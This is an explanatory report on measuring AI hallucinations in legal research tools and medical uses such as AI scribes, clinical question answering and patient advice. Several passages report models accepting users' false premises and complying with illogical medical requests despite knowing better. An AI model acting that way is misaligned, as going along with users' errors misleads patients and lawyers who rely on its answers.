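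Expert grading is slow. The two students who checked HalluHard's judge needed about ten hours for 10 answers. One way to reduce the work is to let a judge model read everything and have experts correct its count. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 answers and flags 600. Experts read all 600 and confirm a serious error in 240. They also read 600 of the 9,400 answers that passed, chosen at random, and find 6 serious errors, or 1%. That implies about 94 missed errors among all the answers that passed, so the estimated rate is

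(240 + 94) / 10,000 = 3.3%.

Using the judge alone would have given a rate of 6%. The experts read 1,200 answers instead of 10,000, but with so few missed errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 4.4%.

Graders also need a severity scale, because a wrong page number and a doubled drug dose should not count equally. OpenAI separated major errors from minor ones in 2025, but in its August 2026 card it counts answers with any factual error. Dangerous errors may be too rare for a small study to find. If one answer in 1,000 contained one, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Heise's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*. If each asked a single question, 900,000 people would receive a dangerous answer at that rate. Studies therefore need separate, larger samples of medical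 and legal questions.

Finally, someone other than the developer should publish the results. A developer can choose which prompts, settings and measures to report, and OpenAI has changed all of them since GPT-5. Outsiders can keep a method fixed, and the EBU (2025) is looking for ways to repeat its study regularly. But outsiders cannot see what people ask in private. A developer could draw the random sample under an outside body's supervision, remove personal details and give the answers to that body's experts. The developer and the outside body would have to agree on the measures and on publication before anyone saw the results.

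## Evidence from legal research

The safeguards described so far should suit law well. Legal sources are official texts that publishers have kept current for decades, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. Companies that sell legal research tools have promised hallucination-free answers or citations, and researchers have tested some of those promises.

### The first test of commercial tools

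LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they launched assistants that use RAG to answer from the companies' databases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of them in spring 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's lawyers.

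The researchers preregistered their 202 questions, meaning they filed them with a public registry before running the test. They therefore couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a fatal crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one group of states help a worker whose disability makes commuting hard? |
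| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claim. Suppose a tool writes that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which did not. It is incomplete if it has no citation, and a refusal is also incomplete. A faithful summary of an overruled case is a hallucination under this definition, and so the outdated 100 mg from the old drug label would be one too.

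The last two columns below give the hallucination rate without incomplete answers, calculated from the other figures, and the average length of an answer.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

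With 202 questions, chance could move the hallucination rates by about 5 or 6 percentage points either way. Grading also adds uncertainty. A fourth evaluator regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of them.

Westlaw's hallucination rate is higher partly because its answers are longer and so contain more claims that could be wrong. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, and its errors were independent, about 31% of its answers would contain a hallucination instead of 21%, still well below Westlaw's 44%. Length cannot explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers.

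The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-4 without any search. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but two of them, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, did so partly by answering less often. When they did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. This is a disappointing result for retrieval, especially since Westlaw's assistant appears to run on GPT-4. The comparison may also favor the tools, because the researchers discouraged GPT-4 from abstaining by telling it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

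These products are now more than two years old. HalluHard tests newer models on legal questions taken mostly from this study, but it counts claims instead of answers, so its results do not show whether legal answers have improved.

### Where the errors came from

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and look for likely causes. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had several causes.

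| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread a source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are informed judgments, because the researchers could not see which parts of a document the model had received. Still, the pattern suggests a better search would help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose model often received a useful document but misread it.

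Some of the search errors came from similar wording. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also asked it for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered a real but obscure decision by another judge. The plaintiff was named William Luther, and the researchers think the similar name misled the search.

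Westlaw's misreadings were more basic. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. In a case about the online game Second Life, it presented the defendant's announcement as the court's ruling. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

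An overruled case is outdated, like an old drug label, but a curator cannot delete it because lawyers still need to read it and it may remain good law on other points. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars for a driver's identity documents as current law while citing the decision that had overturned it.

Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues did not find its assistant citing flagged cases, but it sometimes repeated what a flagged case said without a citation. They suspect that the system writes the text first and then adds citations, leaving out the flagged cases. If so, this safeguard removes the link that would have let readers discover that the text relied on bad law.

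### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This claim covers whether the linked cases exist, but not whether the answer describes them correctly. For example, the link in the answer about Judge Wilgarten led to a real case that he had not decided.

LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* repeats the promise about links but concedes that no such tool can be completely accurate. It adds that a second-generation version with better retrieval addresses many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues did not test that version.

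The dispute with Thomson Reuters was longer. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, had said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The first version of the study, in May 2024, quoted him but tested only Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext objected in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that he had been talking about Westlaw's assistant. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes.

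Both objections were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). After the company granted access, the researchers found that the Westlaw tool, which the company had recommended, hallucinated about twice as often as the tool it had called unsuitable.

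In a reply published by Thomson Reuters, Dahn said the assistant was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the assistant did worse in the study because the study included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask.

Dahn did not name these types. They are most likely the false-premise and factual-recall questions, which make up 52 of the 202. Westlaw gave about 85 accurate answers in all. Even if all of them were to the other 150 questions, its accuracy on those would be at most 57%. Magesh and colleagues report that accuracy was highest on false-premise questions and lower on the kinds that lawyers actually ask.

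The two sides may have defined accuracy differently, since the study counts a correct answer as accurate only if it cites its sources. Their questions also differed. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult ones to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and they warn that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. The 90% figure is meant to describe everyday use, but Dahn did not publish the questions or grading rules behind it.

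In a later post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) recommends saying "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because many people use "hallucinations" only for fabrications. A vendor that uses the word in that narrow sense can truthfully report very few hallucinations for a tool that often misstates real cases.

### Eight systems on European law

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems built from known parts, unlike commercial tools, whose vendors keep their workings private. Each system paired one of two search methods, BM25 or an embedding model called E5, with one of four language models. The 317 questions cover the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them.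 The researchers then tried six of the systems on 142 new questions, half on each law, that another legal expert had written.

The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, according to an automatic checker:

| System | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
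| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 41.1% | – | – |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 21.5% | 13.7% | – | – |
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

On the original questions, BM25 with GPT-5 did best, although two other systems matched it on the GDPR. The worst systems, both using the small Llama model, made an unsupported claim in nearly half of their answers.

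Most affected answers contained only one unsupported claim. BM25 with GPT-5 wrote long answers about the GDPR, averaging 17.9 claims each. The published counts imply that 51 of its roughly 2,670 claims (1.9%) were unsupported, and that these appeared in 30 of the 149 answers. If the errors had been independent, they would have affected about 43 answers, by the arithmetic given earlier.

Das and colleagues conclude that the expert's questions confirm their ranking. The questions do confirm Llama's poor results, but not the winner. BM25 with GPT-5 went from the lowest rate on the civil code (14 answers in 168) to 33.8% (24 in 71), the same as one of the Llama systems, while both GPT-4 systems stayed below 10%. Each half of the new set has only 71 questions, but the rise is too large to put down to chance. A firm that chose BM25 with GPT-5 because of its civil code results would have chosen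 badly for the expert's questions.

The search also explains part of the gap between models on the civil code. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports that, with BM25 on the civil code, the retrieved passages supported about 90% of the content of the reference answers for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but only 65% for Llama and Mixtral. The search runs before the model writes anything, so this share should hardly depend on the model, and with E5 it was about 80% for all four. The BM25 searches were therefore probably not identical, and the 45.8% for Llama seems to reflect poorer passages as well as a weaker model.

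### Unsupported and contradicted claims

The Luxembourg rates look better than those of the commercial tools partly because they use a more lenient definition. The claim-level rates match a measure in the benchmark paper that counts only claims supported by neither the reference answer nor any of the ten retrieved passages. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, 49.6% of claims appeared in the reference answer, another 48.9% appeared only in a passage, and 1.5% appeared in neither.

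Many claims in the middle group are probably correct additions. But the group would also include claims that apply the wrong article of the law and describe it faithfully, which Magesh and colleagues would count as hallucinations. The 8.3% for the best Luxembourg system therefore does not show that it is more reliable than Lexis+ AI was at 17%.

Das and colleagues also publish a "strict" rate, which they define as counting only contradicted claims. The ordinary rate is supposed to count both contradicted claims and those that merely lack support, so the strict rate should never be higher. But for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate. It is also higher in 4 of the other 15 results on the original questions.

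The researchers do not explain this. A likely reason is that the two rates rest on different comparisons. The ordinary rate excludes any claim that a retrieved passage supports, while the strict rate may include every claim that contradicts the reference answer, even if a passage supports it.

The strict rate is also unreliable because the checker is poor at recognizing contradictions. Das and colleagues compared its verdicts with a legal expert's for the benchmark paper. On the civil code, the checker found 8 of the 24 contradicted claims and raised about 25 false alarms. On the GDPR, it found 1 of 7 and raised more than 35 false alarms. The strict rates therefore can't reliably show how common claims that contradict the law are, though a lawyer would care most about those claims.

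### Questions with a false premise

One question in the benchmark is how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The regulation contains no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

Retrieval offers little protection here because laws rarely list the duties they do not impose. The search returns passages on assessments and safeguards because they match the question, and the model has to infer from the registry's absence in those passages that the user is wrong.

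The original benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, too few to rank the systems. BM25 with GPT-5 made no unsupported claims on any of them, while BM25 with Mixtral did so on all five about the civil code. The expert's set is more informative. The published percentages imply that it contains 57 false-premise questions and 58 general ones:

| System | Answers with an unsupported claim, general questions | False-premise questions |
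|---|---|---|
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3% | 9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 17% | 16% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 16% | 32% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 22% | 32% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 44% |
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 47% |

Five of the six systems did worse when the premise was false. However, the rates do not measure how often a system accepted the premise, because an answer can correctly reject it and still make an unsupported claim about something else.

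The commercial tools, by contrast, were most accurate on questions with false premises. Magesh and colleagues made these questions easier to pass by giving credit to a tool that refused to answer if it mentioned finding no relevant sources. Some of their premises were also far-fetched, like the theft of sunlight, while a public registry for data protection sounds plausible. The tools still made occasional mistakes. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a question assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, when she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright.

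A lawyer might catch such a mistake, but someone without legal training may have supplied the false premise. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves often describe their problem in everyday terms or rely on popular misconceptions about the law. According to the paper, the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts such a premise and bases its answer on it. The paper presents this as a plausible concern and does not measure how often it happens.

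### Counting cases in court

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions that involve AI hallucinations. It reportedly contained 2,022 cases by 5 September 2026. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* mentions hallucinations even in filings by prominent law firms, as late as April 2026.

The count of 2,022 cases shows that the problem is widespread, but researchers would also need to know how many filings people had prepared with AI to calculate an error rate. The rate would be about 1% if there were 200,000 such filings, and 0.01% if there were 20 million.

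Researchers are beginning to estimate how many lawsuits involve AI use. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported on work by Daniel Ho, who helped test the commercial legal research tools. More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed that year in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. These signs don't prove that AI was used, and two counties don't represent courts worldwide. But if AI use is this common, even a small error rate would produce many errors.

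The 2,022 cases are also an incomplete count of the errors. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the false citation, as another defendant's lawyer did in *Flycatcher*, and the court mentions it in a decision. Content failures are harder to notice than reference failures, so the database probably misses them more often, although Magesh and colleagues found many of them in the tools that lawyers use.

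For the same reasons, changes in the count are hard to interpret. Charlotin believes that growth has levelled off. This could be because models have improved, lawyers have become more careful, or judges no longer write about every false citation they find.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark for legal work, applies a standard close to that of a court. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, so an otherwise sound memo can fail because of one invented precedent. Good writing or thorough analysis can't compensate for false law. Longer documents are also more likely to fail, since each additional claim could contain a material error.

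Dahn argues that people should also consider how much harm an error does and how useful the rest of the answer is. That is reasonable for a lawyer who treats the answer as a starting point and reads the cases, since a memo with one bad citation may still save hours of searching. A benchmark score of zero better describes the memo's value to someone who files it without reading it.

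## Evidence from medicine

Clinicians use language models to draft notes and to answer questions from the medical literature, and patients ask them for advice. Each use has its own typical errors. A note can include something nobody said, and an answer from the literature can misstate the evidence. Advice can fail even if every fact in it is right, because the patient may misapply it. An error rate measured in one use is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in another.

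### Notes drafted from consultations

An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. A clinician then edits and signs the draft. A hallucination here is a statement in the note that the conversation does not support. Omissions matter more than in most chatbot answers, because the next clinician may have no other account of the visit.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of errors. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 mock primary care consultations. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, wrote the notes. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change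 the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined a commercial AI scribe in real clinics at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used it to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected, and the table counts scores of 4 and 5 as serious. This tool is also two years old.

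| | Asgari and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 41 of 356 notes (11.5%) |
| Serious hallucinations | 84 of 191 (44%) | 9 of 41 (22%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 64 of 356 notes (18%) |
| Serious omissions | 286 of 1,712 (17%) | 7 of 64 (11%) |

The 1.47% looks much lower than the 11.5% because it is a percentage of sentences, not of notes. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. If the errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination, which is three times the rate in the Californian clinics.

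Part of the difference probably arises because the physicians rated their own notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, whereas Asgari and colleagues' reviewers had the transcript. Taylor and colleagues also counted misattributed information, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's, separately as "accidental inclusions", which affected another 9.3% of notes. Asgari and colleagues would probably have called such an error a hallucination. But Asgari and colleagues' average also includes procedures that no clinic would adopt, and one experiment accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

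In both studies, a hallucination was more likely to be serious than an omission. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes in their study contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The Californian physicians found about equal numbers of each, but omissions are hard to notice from memory.

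The serious errors in the Californian notes included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not given, and a statement that a patient had diabetes. Another note left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. In the mock consultations, about 30% of hallucinations reversed what someone had said. These appeared mostly in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

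### How much the instructions matter

Asgari and colleagues could change the error rate considerably without changing the model. The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes under four of their procedures:

| Procedure | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template, stricter style rules, "unknown" for missing facts | 1 | 10 | 74 |
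| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed fields for an electronic record, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Listing the facts first was by far the worst procedure, although it sounds careful and resembles how automatic checkers split an answer into claims. Each extra step may have added another point at which the model could drop or distort something.

The best procedures had fewer errors than notes written by people, according to Asgari and colleagues. They cite a study by Moramarco and colleagues that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The procedure with fixed fields produced about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, but the two teams may have used different thresholds for an omission. Asgari and colleagues were also refining prompts for their own product and tested the revisions on only 25 consultations,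 so the best prompts may suit those conversations better than new ones. With so few major hallucinations, a fall from 4 to 1 could be due to chance.

Direct comparisons of AI-drafted and human notes give mixed results. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluators scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI scribe's notes were more thorough than the clinicians' (4.56 out of 5 versus 3.94) but slightly less accurate (4.67 versus 4.83). An older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, found that AI-drafted summaries for the next doctor on duty were less complete and less correct than physicians' own. For patient safety, the AI drafts averaged 4.06 and the physicians' summaries 4.50.

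A scribe can also transcribe words incorrectly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where the system turned *pantoprazole*, a drug for stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, meaning plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor will notice plant care in a list of medicines, but might not notice one drug name replaced by another. A checker that compares the note with the transcript will not catch mistakes already in the transcript.

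### What clinicians change before signing

The safety of an AI scribe depends on how carefully clinicians read its drafts. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as they checked every note before filing it. They audited their own notes, so the results would not include errors they missed.

Taylor and colleagues obtained the vendor's editing records for 960 notes. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physicians left 143 notes, or 15%, as the scribe had written them.

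These percentages do not show how many errors the physicians corrected. A physician may fix a wrong dose by changing a single word, or rewrite half of a correct note because they dislike the scribe's style. Physicians may also have been right to leave 15% of notes untouched, since they found no fault in 68% of those they rated. To measure correction directly, researchers would have to find the errors in the drafts and check whether they remain in the signed notes.

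Of the 356 rated drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained at least one serious error. At that rate, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts would contain one. The physicians volunteered for the pilot and may have read the drafts more carefully than colleagues who receive a scribe because their hospital bought it.

### Assistants for clinicians' questions

Answers to clinicians' general questions can't be checked against a transcript, and the quality of the evidence varies. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 20,000 questions drawn from guidelines and systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on a question. The models, since superseded, were right about 90% of the time on structured guidelines but only 50% to 60% of the time on systematic reviews. All of them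 did poorly when the evidence was ambiguous. They did better on questions from frequently cited sources, perhaps because widely discussed findings appear more often in the training text.

In Wang and Chen's study, giving the models the top three articles from a search of PubMed, a database of medical research, improved accuracy by 23%. But in the study of 80,502 expert annotations, retrieved passages did not make answers more accurate. Wang and Chen's questions came from published literature, so a search of that literature was more likely to find the answer than it would be for a patient's loosely worded question.

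Companies also sell assistants restricted to medical literature, and the largest recent comparison favours one of them. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with three general models that could search the web. They used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers without knowing which systems had written them and chose the better one or called them equal. The study's main measure is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

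| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

All three general models now have successors. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, less accurate 15%, and about equal 40%.

The study measures preference rather than the number of errors, so an answer can win on accuracy when both contain mistakes. Physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, which is too little to check many facts. Longer answers tended to win on accuracy, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter of the two in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. In the main analysis, though, physicians saw the answers without citations, so they must have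 judged sources by what the text mentioned.

OpenEvidence also emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed it. About half of these had accounts with the company. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin. It also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. The lead authors have no affiliation with the company, and they have published the questions, answers and ratings.

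Feng and colleagues discuss another study that found the opposite, with general models outscoring specialized tools. It may be the 2026 comparison described earlier, in which reviewers flagged more errors in OpenEvidence's answers. The questions in that comparison came from an organization's ChatGPT accounts, and 12 physicians at one institution scored each answer separately. In both studies, the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take different problems to different tools.

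Smaller comparisons do little to settle the matter. *Performance of large language models as an information resource* found no incorrect answers from OpenEvidence to clinicians' questions about a hormonal disorder, but compared it with the older models ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and an early Gemini. In *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026), the developers of a chatbot on long COVID compared it with OpenEvidence on 50 questions. The average accuracy scores were nearly the same, at 4.32 and 4.30 out of 5, but three of OpenEvidence's answers, and none of the chatbot's, received the lowest possible score on at least one measure.

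GPT-4o, an old model, gave those scores, and Feng and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust grading by language models. They had each of the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, where a biased judge could mislead most.

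### How medical studies measure grounding

A preference for one assistant over another does not show whether the preferred assistant's citations support its statements. On HalluHard's medical questions, the judge faulted many cited claims even when the models could search. Developers of medical systems often choose retrieval because it should make answers traceable to evidence, but most do not report whether it does.

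Zhao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care and found that 41 (26%) evaluated whether answers were faithful to the retrieved evidence. Only 22 (14%) did so in fine detail, though detailed evaluation makes it easier to catch a single unsupported dose.

The studies also reported little about how reliable their graders were. People evaluated the answers in 94 studies, but only 26 of these reported how well the evaluators agreed. Forty-one studies used a judge model, and only 15 of those reported any measure to control its biases.

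### False details in the patient's record

An AI scribe's error can become part of the source material for another model. If a physician signs a note that wrongly lists diabetes, a model that later summarizes the record or suggests treatment can repeat the error even though its output is grounded in the record.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one fabricated medical detail, such as a nonexistent blood test, into each of a set of otherwise standard clinical cases. They recorded whether the model questioned the detail or treated it as real and built on it. GPT-4o had adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 53% of runs, and the newer GPT-5 did so in 65%. Adding a single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

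OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so these rates do not describe its current models. But the increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5 shows that a newer model can be easier to mislead. GPT-5 made far fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, but did worse when the question already contained an error.

The cautionary prompt worked well, but its value in a hospital also depends on how it affects cases without false details. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cases contain a false detail. At the measured rates, the prompt would prevent the model from adopting about 6 of them. If it also led the model to question a true detail in 5% of the other 990 cases, clinicians would get about 50 unnecessary warnings. A rare disease or a new drug could trigger many of these, because its name may not have appeared in the model's training data.

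A larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested nine models with more than a million prompts. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026), the models could repeat false medical claims in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions about health. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models were generally less susceptible, with exceptions. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a model's size alone and has to test how the model handles errors in records.

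### Advice to patients

Patients' questions can also contain false claims, and a model may go along with them. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that GPT-4 and other models of its generation complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, even though they had the knowledge to object. Further training on such requests made the models better at challenging them.

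A factually correct answer can still endanger a patient. In a hypothetical example, a patient with severe kidney disease asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug but doesn't mention the disease. The model answers 200 mg, the correct limit for adults with healthy kidneys, and the patient could then take four times their own limit of 50 mg. A factuality benchmark would mark the answer correct, and a grounding check would pass it because the drug's label supports it.

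A pharmacist would have asked about kidney disease before answering. Models can ask too, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 almost always answered medical questions even when essential details were missing.

Patients may also misunderstand a correct answer. The American Medical Association recommends writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade level, roughly that of an 11- or 12-year-old. In *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, every model tested, including OpenEvidence, wrote above that level. Most of those models are long out of date. Users can ask for simpler language, but a patient who has misunderstood an answer may not realize they need to.

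A calculation with invented figures shows how these steps combine. Suppose patients mention the essential details 80% of the time, the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, and patients apply a correct answer properly 70% of the time. The share who get and properly apply the right advice is

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 53%.

Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% would increase this share to only 55%. If better questioning instead gave the model the essential details 95% of the time, the share would rise to 63%. Curated sources can reduce factual errors, as they did in the Japanese comparison of cancer chatbots, but they do not supply missing details about the patient, such as kidney function.

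Tests that give a model a complete case and grade its reply measure only the middle factor. To measure all three, researchers have to let people describe a problem in their own words, then record what those people decide to do. Randomly assigning some participants to use their ordinary sources instead of the chatbot would show whether the chatbot improves decisions.

### From errors to harm

The severity scores in the studies of scribes describe what could happen if nobody corrected an error. An error can injure a patient only if a clinician misses it and someone acts on it. If clinicians missed one in ten of the roughly 400 serious errors estimated for the Californian drafts, about 40 would reach the signed record. If someone then acted on one in ten of those, about 4 would affect a patient's care. Nobody has measured either proportion in that pilot, and if both were one in two, about 100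 errors would affect care.

Few studies have examined this chain. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which proposes a reporting checklist for the field, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies on medical summaries. Only one of the 30 analysed the risks to patients, and only two tested their system on data from elsewhere. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, which reflects differences in tasks and definitions as much as differences between models. Zhao and colleagues found a formal safety evaluation in 45 of the 157 studies of retrieval in health care, most of which were offline tests.

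A tool's harms also have to be compared with the harms that occur without it, since clinicians make mistakes too. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared written answers to cases from Kenya. Clinicians averaged 2.86 for following guidelines, while the models, which have since been superseded, averaged 4.25 to 4.72. The models also scored better on omissions and on the severity of possible harm. However, busy clinicians may leave steps out of a written answer that they would take with a patient. Still, a model with a known error rate could improve care where the alternative is worse, or add risk where clinicians already do well.

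Scribes may have benefits that an error count doesn't measure. The cardiology clinic that found plant care in its notes also reported about 30% less documentation time per visit and more eye contact between doctor and patient. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists reduced burnout among the early findings, but says the effects of added and missing information on safety and health still need research.

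Measuring those effects would take a large study, because serious injuries from a wrong note are presumably rare. Suppose they follow 1 in 10,000 visits when clinicians write their own notes, and a scribe doubles the rate. Researchers would need about 235,000 visits with the scribe and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a rollout on that scale, in which scribes assisted with more than 300,000 encounters in ten weeks. Researchers would still have to follow the patients afterwards and trace injuries back to what the notes said.
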